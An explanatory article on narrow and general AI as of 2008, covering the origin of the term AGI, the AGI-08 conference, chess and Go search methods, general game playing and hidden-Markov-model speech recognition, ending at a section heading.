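# Narrow and general AI in 2008: what specialised systems could do and the problem of combining them

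## What narrow AI and general AI meant in 2008

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) can do one task, or a few related tasks, but its skill does not carry over to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and perform a very wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for. In 2008 every AI system in practical use was narrow. Programs beat the best human chess players, turned speech into text, translated between languages and filtered spam. In a contest in late 2007, driverless cars found their way through the streets of a mock town. None of these systems could do another's task; a chess program, for example, could not read e-mail or detect spam.

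Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought the field had lost sight of its purpose, while others thought that a science progresses by solving one problem at a time. Many of those who wanted a general system suspected that much of the difficulty lay in combining abilities that already existed separately.

### The founding aim and the specialities

The field took its name from a grant proposal that John McCarthy wrote in 1955 with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College the following year. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes their view that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the capacity of the computers.

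The 1955 proposal was less unified than its conjecture. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026), a critic of the label, regards it as marketing from the start, used because the four proposers needed one name for diverse problems, including programming languages, the theory of how hard computations are, and neural networks (programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells). If Bender is right, the field's later division had already begun in 1955.

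Ten people attended the 1956 meeting, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). They and their students were soon divided over whether to build on logic or on looser reasoning by analogy, and over whether to imitate the mind's ideas or the brain's cells. Most projects stayed small through the 1970s. In the 1980s companies took up "expert systems", programs that applied AI methods to a limited subject such as medical diagnosis or mineral prospecting. The boom was short, and the long period of cutbacks that followed became known as the AI winter.

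By 2008 several of AI's original problems had become specialities that relied little on one another. Speech recognition researchers had their own conferences, datasets and way of scoring results, and so did translation researchers.

### How a specialised system worked

Two ideas account for most of what these systems could do. One is search, in which the computer tries out possible sequences of actions internally and picks the one that leads to the best outcome. For example, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on a checkers program named Chinook in 1989, and by 1994 it was searching at least 19 plies deep, a ply being one move by one side. The number of sequences multiplies with each ply. With eight choices at each turn, there are 4,096 sequences of four plies and almost 17 million of eight, so a search program needs great speed and ways of discarding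 hopeless lines early. Chinook also stored the exact outcome of every position with eight or fewer pieces on the board, about 444 billion positions. In 2007 Schaeffer's team completed a proof that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly.

The other idea is learning from examples. The programmer supplies many cases, often with the right answers, and a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output fits them. The programmer does not write down the rules of the task. A translation program of this kind starts from many French sentences paired with their English versions. When *chat* appears in a French sentence, *cat* tends to appear in the English one, and from enough of these matches the program can estimate which words translate which, without a dictionary or a grammar.

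Training data are the cases a program learns from. Researchers test whether it has learned anything by running it on test data, which are cases they kept out of training. They keep the two separate because a program that merely stored its training cases would answer all of them correctly but be useless on new ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring, so that different groups can compare their systems. A good score is evidence of how a system will do on similar problems, but it may be very little evidence of how it will do on others.

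Transfer means using what was learned on one task to do another better, or with less training. People do this constantly. A good checkers player who takes up chess already knows about taking turns, thinking ahead and giving up a piece to gain a better one. The checkers program Chinook had 444 billion stored positions, but none of them would help it play chess.

If skills do not transfer, an obvious alternative is to put several specialised systems in one machine. Each would be a module, a self-contained part of a larger system that does one job and passes its result on. A telephone interpreter, for example, could have a speech module that transcribes spoken French and a translation module that turns the transcript into English. If the modules are simply chained and the first gets a word wrong, the second translates the wrong word. Integration is more ambitious. The modules work as one system,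 and each can use the others' results, so a nonsensical translation would count as evidence that the speech module had made a mistake.

### Strong and weak, narrow and general

The terms "narrow" and "general" AI came into use later than "weak" and "strong" AI, an older pair that caused much confusion. Searle (1980) drew the older distinction in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. In weak AI, the computer is a tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, and that the program explains how human understanding works. Searle rejected the strong claim with a thought experiment in which he was locked in a room, matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols by following rules written in English. His replies might pass for those of a native speaker, but he would understand no Chinese, and he held that a computer following the same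 rules would understand no more than he did.

Searle's argument does not depend on how many things a program can do. His main example was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose program answered questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's illustrations, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, and the program has to infer that he did not eat it. This ability is clearly narrow, yet enthusiasts made the strong claim about this program. Searle also meant his argument to cover every possible program. In his view, even a fully general machine, able to do any job a person can do, would have no mind if all it did was run a program.

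Gubrud (1997) used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would tempt rival powers to strike first. By advanced AI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that they did not have to be "conscious". He defined them by whether they could do the work, which is a clearly different question from Searle's.

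Gubrud's usage does not seem to have spread the term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Peter Voss, another researcher who wanted to return to building thinking machines, described the same occasion to an interviewer for Intel, but said that he, Goertzel and Legg had settled on the name together.

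According to Goertzel, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel meant by AGI, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel found the pairing awkward because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of a chess machine as good as IBM's Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense. The confusion persisted. In *Whatever Happened To AI?*, a June 2008 discussion on the technology site Slashdot, one commenter described strong AI as computers that think like humans and classed expert systems and Amazon's recommendations as weak AI, using Searle's terms for a distinction of range and ambition.

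Goertzel concedes that no real system is totally general, so generality comes in degrees. It is also separate from skill. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. People now often conflate generality with skill, or leave "general" undefined. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that when the head of NVIDIA and OpenAI's president spoke in September 2026 of AGI having arrived, neither gave a definition or a test.

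### The Memphis conference

The people who had adopted the new term held their first international conference, AGI-08, in Memphis, Tennessee, from 1 to 3 March 2008. Williams (2007), in *CFP*, sent the call for papers to a research mailing list in April 2007. In it, the organisers complained that AI had set out to build thinking machines, but that this had proved very difficult and researchers had turned to specific tasks in narrow domains "as steps in this direction". They argued that returning to the original goal was now both necessary and feasible.

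As the phrase about steps shows, the organisers saw some value in specialised work and did not think it had been a mistake to begin it. They objected that work on these steps had replaced work on the larger goal. They asked in particular for projects with a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, an engineering plan for implementing that theory on a computer, and some concrete results already.

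The conference was modest in size, with 66 submissions, more than 130 attendees and over 60 people at a workshop afterwards, according to its site, AGI-08 (2008). The organisers accepted 49 papers, about three in four, which suggests that they wanted to bring a community together more than to select the best work, and they said they welcomed ideas at very different stages of maturity. The programme committee included people from IBM Research and Intel as well as from universities, so the meeting was not purely one of outsiders.

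The papers in *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008) shared a goal but little else. Their abstracts describe a method for approximating a mathematically ideal agent that no computer could run exactly, a plan to control a robot with some 15,000 separately evolved neural-network modules, and a simulated four-year-old in the online world Second Life that reasoned about beliefs. Another paper proposed that a system should get its knowledge from the huge collections of text, images and video already online. One group listed the mental phenomena that a generally intelligent system ought to exhibit, and reported that few existing systems dealt with more than a handful of them and that none could account for them all. In 2008, AGI was therefore the name of a goal that its own advocates had not yet met.

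### The case for specialising

Others in AI shared the discontent voiced in Memphis. Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, had told an interviewer in about 1997 that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" and that no one had yet tackled general intelligence. In 1961 he had announced that an era of intelligent problem-solving machines was about to begin. Ronald Brachman, a former president of the main American AI association, had called for the field's specialities to reunite. In 2008 Douglas Lenat, who sat on the AGI-08 programme committee and whose company Cycorp was encoding everyday knowledge by hand, compared the state of AI to raisin bread, with small bits of AI scattered through products that were mostly something else.

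Specialised AI systems already worked in 2008, and plenty of people were content with them. In the article that started the Slashdot discussion, the journalist James Gaskin wrote that AI was a huge disappointment to anyone expecting self-aware machines, but was at work in every web search, film recommendation and telephone voice system. Several commenters added that people stop calling a problem AI once somebody has solved it, which would make the field look less successful than it was.

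Researchers also had practical reasons to specialise. A group with a benchmark could show that its system made fewer errors than last year's, but progress towards general intelligence couldn't be shown this way because there was no agreed definition of it. Goertzel mentions a survey by Legg and a colleague that collected more than seventy definitions. Measurable progress is much easier to fund, and people distrusted grand promises after the AI winter. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines in those years was considered "a nutcase". A good specialised system could also be sold long before anyone had worked out how to build a general one.

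Narrow systems often came out of methods that could be used for many tasks. Schaeffer concluded from game programs that heavy search could produce excellent results with very little knowledge of the particular game, and he pointed to uses of the same approach in bioinformatics and optimisation. Statistical translation began when Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM took ideas they had already applied to speech recognition and tried them on pairs of texts. In each case, however, a team of researchers had to adapt the techniques and build a new system for the new task.

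## Chess programs and game search

By 2008 a chess program on an ordinary personal computer could beat the world champion. Chess was the clearest success of narrow AI. The programs relied mainly on search, supported by a great deal of hand-coded chess knowledge.

### How a program chose a move

The basic design of chess programs predates the term "artificial intelligence". *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described a program that looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions it reaches and works back from those scores to choose a move.

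The possible continuations form a game tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move or reply is a branch to a new position. A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game would play perfectly. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Tsan-sheng Hsu, 2013) goes through Shannon's estimate of the number of possible games. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities. A typical game has 40 such pairs of moves, which makes 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>, possible games. No computer could examine them all, so the program has to stop at some depth and estimate who is winning.

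The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's example gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracted half a point for certain weak pawns and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king counted 200, so losing it outweighed everything else. The score is White's total minus Black's. Shannon saw that such a score is useless in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a defended pawn, White is a pawn ahead by this count, although Black is about to take the queen. Later programs therefore kept searching until no captures were left.

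Minimax is the rule for working back from the scores. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions scored +3 and +1, where positive numbers favour White. After B, they lead to −2 and +9. Black will pick the reply with the lower score, so A is worth +1 and B is worth −2, and White should play A even though B could lead to the highest score. In a deeper tree the program repeats this ply by ply, taking the minimum where Black moves and the maximum where White moves, until it reaches the root.

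Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move as a full search with less work. Suppose the program has examined move A and found it worth +1 to White. It then examines the first reply to move B and finds a score of −2. Black can hold White to −2 or less after B, so B is worse than A and the program can skip the other reply. The saving depends on examining good moves first. If the program had started with B, it would have had to examine all four positions.

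A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a full search to a depth of eight plies reaches 35<sup>8</sup> final positions, about 2.25 trillion. If the best move always comes first, alpha-beta needs to examine only 2 × 35<sup>4</sup> − 1 of them, or 3,001,249. For *w* moves per position and an even depth *d*, the minimum is 2*w*<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1, so alpha-beta can search nearly twice as deep as a full search in the same time. A program can't know the best move before searching, but according to Netlib's *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, real chess programs came close to perfect ordering. They searched to a shallow depth first and used the results to order the moves for the next, deeper search. They also kept a table of positions already examined, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position.

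Chess programs also use an opening book and an endgame table. The opening book lists good first moves, taken from strong players' games and earlier analysis, which the program plays without searching. The endgame table gives the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it backwards, starting from every possible checkmate and working out which positions lead there, much as Schaeffer's team did for checkers. By 2008 the tables covered most chess endings with up to six pieces, including the kings.

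### Deep Blue, Deep Fritz and Rybka

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes the machine as the first computer to defeat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls, and gives its speed as 200 million positions per second. At that rate a full eight-ply search would take more than three hours, while an alpha-beta search to the same depth could take as little as about 15 milliseconds.

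Deep Blue's speed came from special hardware. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) describes chips designed only for chess, each searching 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Deep Blue had 480 of them, though it could not keep them all busy at once. Hsu suggests that a newer chip, searching perhaps 30 million positions per second, might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

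In late 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4 to 2 without losing a game. It needed no special chess chip and ran on a personal computer with two Intel processors. According to Fandom's wiki page *Deep Blue*, it evaluated only 8 million positions per second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, but searched to an average depth of 17 to 18 plies in the middlegame.

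Pruning alone can't explain a search depth of 17 plies. With 35 moves available at each ply, alpha-beta would have to examine about 81 trillion final positions even with perfect move ordering, and Deep Fritz would have needed almost four months to choose a single move. Programs of its generation also searched unpromising moves much less deeply than promising ones. Shannon had already distinguished exhaustive programs, which he called type A, from selective ones, which he called type B. Deep Fritz owed its strength to a mixture of the two approaches, and in particular to better rules for deciding which moves to ignore.

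By 2008 the leading chess program was Rybka, written by Vasik Rajlich. Chess players compare strength on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, counting draws as half. Rybka was rated above 3,000 on the computer lists, while the best human players were rated about 2,800. The lists were based mostly on games between programs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but there was little doubt that Rybka was stronger.

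Alpha-beta works for any game in which two opponents take turns and can see the whole board, and Chinook used it for checkers. But a chess program's evaluation function, opening book and rules about which moves to ignore were specific to chess. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, attribute part of the success of game programs to years of "relentless knowledge-engineering effort" by their developers.

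### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

Even the general part of the design failed in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A common estimate is 250 legal moves per position. With that many moves, the smallest alpha-beta tree of eight plies has 7.8 billion final positions, about 2,600 times as many as in chess.

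The evaluation function was a worse problem. A chess program can play surprisingly well by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a large group may be worth nothing because the opponent is certain to capture it later. Working out whether a group will be captured can itself take a long calculation. In 1998 Martin Müller, a Go programmer and strong amateur, beat one of the best programs after letting it place 29 handicap stones before his first move. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues (2010) remark in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* that a handicap that large makes no sense between people.

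The advance came from a method that needs no evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good a position is by playing many games from it to the end, with largely random moves, and counting the wins. A single random game says almost nothing, but over thousands of them the side with the better position usually wins more often. The program keeps a small tree of positions in memory, with the number of games and wins for each move, and repeats four steps until its time is up:

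1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves through the stored tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it.
2. It plays the game out from there to the end.
3. It adds the result to the counts for every move it followed in the tree.
4. It adds the new position to the tree.

The first step needs a rule for choosing which move to try. Always taking the move with the most wins so far would be a mistake, since a good move may have lost its first few games by bad luck. The best-known rule, called UCT, gives each move the score

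*W*/*n* + *C* √(ln *N* / *n*)

and tries the move with the highest score. Here *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *W* is the number of those games it won, and *N* is the number of games played from the position as a whole. The constant *C* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *C* is 0.5 and the program has played 100 games from a position. One move has won 36 games out of 60 and another 5 out of 10. The first has the better record, but its score is 0.74 against 0.84 for the second, so the program tries the second again. If that move goes on winning only half its games, the second term shrinks with each trial and the program returns to the first. The tree therefore grows deep along good lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

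MoGo, a program developed in France that used this method, beat the professional Kim Myungwan by 1.5 points at the US Go Congress in Portland on 7 August 2008 (American Go E-Journal, 2008). It had a nine-stone handicap and ran on 800 processors of a borrowed supercomputer. Rimmel and colleagues count this as the first win by any program over a professional on the full board. However, nine stones is the largest handicap normally used, and Kim put MoGo's level at "two or maybe three dan", the level of a good amateur. Kim had also won two of three quick games against MoGo, one with a nine-stone handicap and one with eleven.

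Kim noticed that once MoGo was ahead, it played safely, even giving up stones, rather than extending its lead. It played this way because the program counts won games, not points, and so ranks a certain win by half a point above a likely win by twenty.

MoGo also used some hand-made knowledge. Rimmel and colleagues explain that its playouts were only partly random. The program first tried to save stones that were about to be captured, then looked for moves next to the last one that fitted a set of handcrafted patterns, and chose at random only if it found none. Patterns that made the playouts stronger could make the whole program weaker. It mattered more that the playouts were fair to both sides. In a race between two groups to capture each other, the playouts might give each side an even chance when any experienced player could see who would win, and nobody had solved this problem. In 2009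 MoGo beat Chou Chun-hsun, a top professional, with a seven-stone handicap, but a few months later none of four leading programs could do the same.

### Programs that received the rules at the start

People may have supplied most of the knowledge in chess programs. Keeping the game secret until play begins tests what a program can do without such help. Researchers at Stanford University started an annual competition on this principle in 2005. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes its aim as developing systems that learn to play many different games skilfully from the rules alone.

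At the start of a match, a central server sends each program the rules in a logical language. The rules specify the opening position, which moves are legal, what each move changes, when the game ends and how many points each player gets. Describing tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines, and chess takes several hundred. The organisers scramble the names of pieces and moves, so a program cannot recognise a game by looking for the word "bishop". The programs have a fixed time to prepare and then a shorter time for each move. The games have included checkers on a cylindrical board and nine games of tic-tac-toe at once.

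Early entrants kept the chess design and tried to make the evaluation function general. They scored positions by features that many games share, such as how many moves each player has. Cluneplayer won in 2005 by playing practice games during the preparation time to learn how much weight to give each feature. The 2006 final used a form of checkers in which players must capture when they can. Cluneplayer gave a large weight to restricting its opponent's moves, and Genesereth and Björnsson recount that the best way it found to do this was to give away its own pieces.

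CadiaPlayer, which Björnsson and Finnsson built at Reykjavik University, chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search and had no evaluation function. It translated the rules of each game into the programming language Prolog to generate legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Because the games could have any number of players, each with separate aims, it kept a separate tree of statistics for every player. It won the competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012. In the 2007 preliminaries it played more than 40 types of game, and in the harder second half it took over 85 per cent of the available points, while its closest rivals all took well under 70.

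CadiaPlayer also had to do without MoGo's handcrafted patterns, and at first it made serious mistakes as a result. In Breakthrough, where the first player to get a piece across the board wins, it often advanced a piece to where the opponent could simply take it. Taking the piece was the only good reply, but random playouts seldom included it, so the bad move looked strong. Björnsson and Finnsson had the program record each move's average result across all positions where it was played, and favour the successful moves in its playouts. The new version won 89 per cent of its games against the old one at Breakthrough, but only 49 per cent at Connect-4, where hardly any move is good in most positions.

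CadiaPlayer was general within narrow limits. It could play games that its makers had never seen, which no chess program could do. But every game had to be finite, with no chance or hidden information, and its rules had to be supplied in full in the right language. Even within these limits, its performance was uneven. In some chess-like games the random playouts ran too long to be useful, and Björnsson and Finnsson call the method "helpless" on complex single-player puzzles.

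The programs also transferred little of what they learned from one game to another. CadiaPlayer learned only about the game it was playing. A group at the University of Texas built a program that used general features from one game to learn another faster. It finished near the top in the first few competitions but never won. In their 2013 review, Genesereth and Björnsson conceded that the technology had found no widespread use outside the competition. They also described a much harder version in which a program gets no rules, only sensors, means of acting and a measure of success. They did not expect anyone to work on it soon.

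### AlphaZero and language models

Programs that combined Monte Carlo tree search with learning later beat the best human Go players. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, which used a single method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights. For each position, the network gave every move a probability, which guided the search, and estimated the final result, which replaced the playouts. The program played against itself, and training adjusted the network to match the moves the search had selected and the results of the games.

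AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Its makers had supplied no evaluation function, opening book or endgame table, so the method was far more general than Deep Blue's. The trained systems were still narrow, because each game had a separate network and the one for chess couldn't play Go.

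Language models can play chess differently, by treating a game as a text in which each move is the next word. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a version of Meta's language model Llama, trained specially for chess, reached about 2,630 Elo, which is grandmaster level. The paper also describes a smaller model by another researcher that did well as White but lost every game as Black. In its training games, a strong chess program had always played White. This is an example of brittleness, in which a system fails sharply when conditions differ slightly from those it was trained for.

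General-purpose models, which learn from broad collections of data rather than mainly from chess, were much weaker. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* compared several of them with players on Chess.com, where the average rating is 611 and the world's best player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated 2,839. Only OpenAI's o3 did better than the average player.

Less than a year later the results were very different. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), from October, presents Queen, a language model trained in seven rounds on the results of search. Its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 on the scale of another site, Lichess. General-purpose models from OpenAI and Google trailed it by more than 600 and 450 points, so their ratings were at most about 2,100 and 2,250. The two sites' ratings are not interchangeable, and each model in the later test played only 32 games, but the general-purpose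 models' ratings are those of strong club players, though still far below Rybka's level in 2008.

The general-purpose models, however, can play other games without a new system for each. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 39 of them that had played one another at up to ten games, including chess (8,838 matches), poker, bargaining and a word-association game. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall, 63 Elo points ahead of the next model, which means it would be expected to win about 59 per cent of the points between them. These ratings compare the models only with each other, not with people.

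Skill still varied from game to game. Plomecka and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost the same overall rating at the time. Opus 5 beat Sol at every board game of pure strategy except chess, while Sol won at poker by 118 to 82.

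## Speech recognition

A speech recogniser starts from a sound wave, which differs each time a word is spoken, whereas a chess program starts from an exact position. By 2008 recognisers could take dictation from one person with a good microphone and make only 5 to 10 errors per hundred words. When several people talked around a table, even the best systems made about 40.

The design dated from the 1970s, when groups at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM began to treat recognition as a problem of probability. James and Janet Baker developed an early example, DRAGON, in 1974, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) reports that almost all large-vocabulary recognisers still worked this way and the basic framework had changed little in a decade or more.

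### From sound to speech sounds

Suppose someone says "Stop that", an example from Gales and Young. The recogniser cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, called frames, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. A phrase lasting 0.8 seconds gives about 80 frames. For each frame, the program measures the energy in around 20 frequency bands, spaced to approximate the response of the human ear. It condenses these measurements and adds figures for how fast they are changing. This gives a list of about 40 numbers for each frame, called its acoustic features.

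The acoustic model relates these features to phones, the basic sounds of a language, of which English has about 40. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phones in each word, so "that" is *th*, *ae*, *t*. A hidden Markov model represents each phone as a chain of states, usually three, for roughly its beginning, middle and end. At each new frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and each option has a probability. When a speaker draws out a vowel, the model stays in the same states for more frames. The model is called "hidden" because the recogniser can measure the features but has to infer the states.

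Each state has its own probability distribution over the features. The features of a given sound form separate clusters for men and women, and for people with different accents. A single Gaussian, or bell curve, has only one centre, so recognisers used a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of several bell curves.

Neighbouring sounds also change how a phone sounds. The "oo" in "mood" differs from the "oo" in "cool", and the *p* in "stop that" loses its usual burst of air because of the consonant that follows. Developers therefore made a separate model of each phone for every pair of neighbours. With 40 phones there are 64,000 combinations, too many to learn from the available recordings, so they pooled similar states until 1,000 to 10,000 remained.

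The training data were recordings with transcripts, which did not need to mark where each phone began. Training started with crude models, estimated which frames belonged to which states, adjusted the models to fit, and repeated the last two steps.

### Choosing between phrases that sound alike

The recogniser has to find the words *W* that are most probable given the sound. That probability is hard to model directly, but Bayes' rule breaks it into parts that are easier to estimate:

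P(*W* | sound) = P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(sound)

P(sound) is the same whichever words the program considers, so the program can ignore it and choose the words *W* that maximise P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*). This is the noisy-channel rule, which treats speech as a message garbled by a noisy line. The acoustic model supplies the first term, and a language model supplies the second by assigning probabilities to sequences of words without regard to the sound.

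The usual language model was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the one, two or three words before it. Developers estimated the probabilities by counting word sequences in a training text. If "hard to" occurs 10,000 times and "hard to recognise" 30 times, the probability of "recognise" after "hard to" is 0.003. Many reasonable sequences never occur in the training text, so developers reserved a little probability for them and estimated it from shorter sequences.

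The phrases "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike. Suppose the speaker has just said "it is hard to", and the model looks at only one preceding word. The probabilities might be:

- For "recognise speech", 1/10,000 for "recognise" after "to" and 1/100 for "speech" after "recognise". Their product is one in a million.
- For "wreck a nice beach", 1/50,000 for "wreck" after "to", 1/10 for "a" after "wreck", 1/500 for "nice" after "a" and 1/500 for "beach" after "nice". Their product is one in 125 billion.

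The language model thus makes "recognise speech" 125,000 times more probable than "wreck a nice beach". Even if the sound fits "wreck a nice beach" 50 times better, "recognise speech" is still 2,500 times more probable overall. Real systems gave the language model still more weight, because the acoustic model treated overlapping frames as independent evidence and so exaggerated small differences in sound. Developers multiplied the logarithm of P(*W*) by a constant, typically between 8 and 20.

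A recogniser can't score every possible sentence in full, so it uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best path through the states. For each frame *t* and state *j*, it calculates

*φ*<sub>t</sub>(*j*) = max<sub>i</sub> [*φ*<sub>t−1</sub>(*i*) × *a*<sub>ij</sub>] × *b*<sub>j</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *φ*<sub>t</sub>(*j*) is the probability of the best path that ends in state *j* at frame *t*, *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and *b*<sub>j</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub>) measures how well the features fit state *j*. Suppose one path reaches a state with a probability of 0.010 × 0.6 = 0.006 and another with 0.020 × 0.4 = 0.008. The program keeps only the second, because later frames will affect both equally. After the last frame, it traces the surviving choices back to find the words.

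With a large vocabulary there are still too many paths to search, so the program also drops those that score far below the best one. This can discard the right sentence if its early part scores poorly, whereas alpha-beta pruning in chess never changes the chosen move.

### Word error rate and the NIST tests

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Harper (2011), in *Babel*, a briefing on a US intelligence research programme, gives an example in which the speaker says the six words "it is hard to recognise speech" and the recogniser produces "it's hard to wreck a nice beach". The scoring treats "it's" as "it is". Two words are wrong ("wreck" and "beach") and two are extra ("a" and "nice"), so the rate is 4/6, or about 67 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if there are enough extra words. It also weights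 every word equally, so a missing "not" counts the same as a missing "the".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had organised public tests since the 1980s, moving to harder kinds of speech as results improved. The early tests used sentences read aloud, first with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and later with 5,000 and 20,000. NIST tested broadcast news from 1996 to 1999. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the lowest error rate that year as 13.5 per cent, down from 16.2 per cent the year before. NIST also tested telephone conversation for many years. Its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* records tests of both broadcast news and telephone calls from 2002 to 2004. The series then concentrated on meetings, with tests in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009.

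Meetings were much harder to transcribe. In *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo report lowest error rates of 40.6 per cent for conference meetings and 49.8 per cent for lectures, using recordings from several microphones placed away from the speakers. The higher rate for lectures is surprising because they had less overlapping speech. Accented English is a likely reason, since most of the lectures came from laboratories in continental Europe.

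The type of speech mattered just as much in other languages. In a 2008 evaluation of speech recognition in Dutch and Flemish, the best error rate for Flemish was 15.9 per cent on broadcast news and 46.1 per cent on telephone conversations (van Leeuwen, Kessens and colleagues, 2009).

People did far better on comparable material. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) puts careful human transcribers' error rate below 0.4 per cent for newspaper sentences read aloud and below 4 per cent for telephone conversations. These figures somewhat overstate ordinary human accuracy, since the transcribers could listen repeatedly and some worked in committees. Lippmann's comparison also overstates what any one machine could do, because it uses the best system's result on each test and no single system did so well on all of them. Fiscus and colleagues recall that by 2002 machine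 error rates on broadcast news were falling towards six times the human rate, which NIST considered close enough to look for a harder problem.

### Dictation, telephone menus and GOOG-411

Dictation software was the most direct use of the technology. Dragon Dictate, released in 1990 for about $9,000, required a pause after every word, according to Sonix's *Automatic speech recognition*. By 2008 its successor, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, cost a small fraction of that, accepted continuous speech and adapted to its owner's voice. Conditions for dictation were favourable because there was one cooperative speaker, a microphone close to the mouth and someone at hand to correct mistakes.

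Telephone menus had to work for any caller, often on a poor line, so they limited the words a caller could use. Perplexity measures roughly how many words a recogniser has to choose between at each point. Lippmann gives a value of 10 for spoken digits and 45 to 160 for sentences from business newspapers. A menu that asks the caller to say "billing" or "repairs" has a perplexity of about two, but it cannot handle requests its designers did not anticipate.

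GOOG-411, which Google launched in 2007, was more ambitious. Callers in the United States rang a free number, said a city and state, and then named a business or a category such as "hardware stores". The recogniser turned the request into a Google Maps search, and a synthetic voice read out up to eight results. The caller could then be connected to a business or receive its details by text message. The service had no human operators to take difficult calls.

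In *Deploying GOOG-411*, Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues measured the share of requests that the system correctly understood and accepted, with false acceptances held at 10 per cent. Using 64 times as many recordings to train the acoustic model raised this share by only 8 percentage points. The source of text for the language model mattered more. Typed Google Maps searches worked best, and transcribed calls were 6 points behind. Databases of official business names were 33 points behind typed searches, because callers say "Starbucks" rather than "Starbucks Coffee". Typed searches also differed from speech in some ways, as "real estate" was a frequent search but an uncommon spoken request.

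Over seven months, the share of requests that GOOG-411 correctly accepted rose by about 25 percentage points. Google withheld the absolute figures, partly for competitive reasons, but Bacchiani and colleagues presumed that it was comparable to other commercial systems, which understood 50 to 80 per cent of requests.

In November 2008 Google launched Search by Voice, which let people speak any web search into a smartphone. Schalkwyk (2010), in *Google Search by Voice*, presents GOOG-411 as the company's first step towards it. A later version had a vocabulary of a million words and a language model trained on 230 billion words of typed searches. Chelba, Bikel and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured its error rate at 16.8 per cent. With a smaller language model, built from the same searches but containing about one-850th as many word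 sequences, the rate was 18.8 per cent, only two points higher. The test speakers read out searches that the researchers had given them, which was probably easier for the system than everyday use.

### Where recognisers failed

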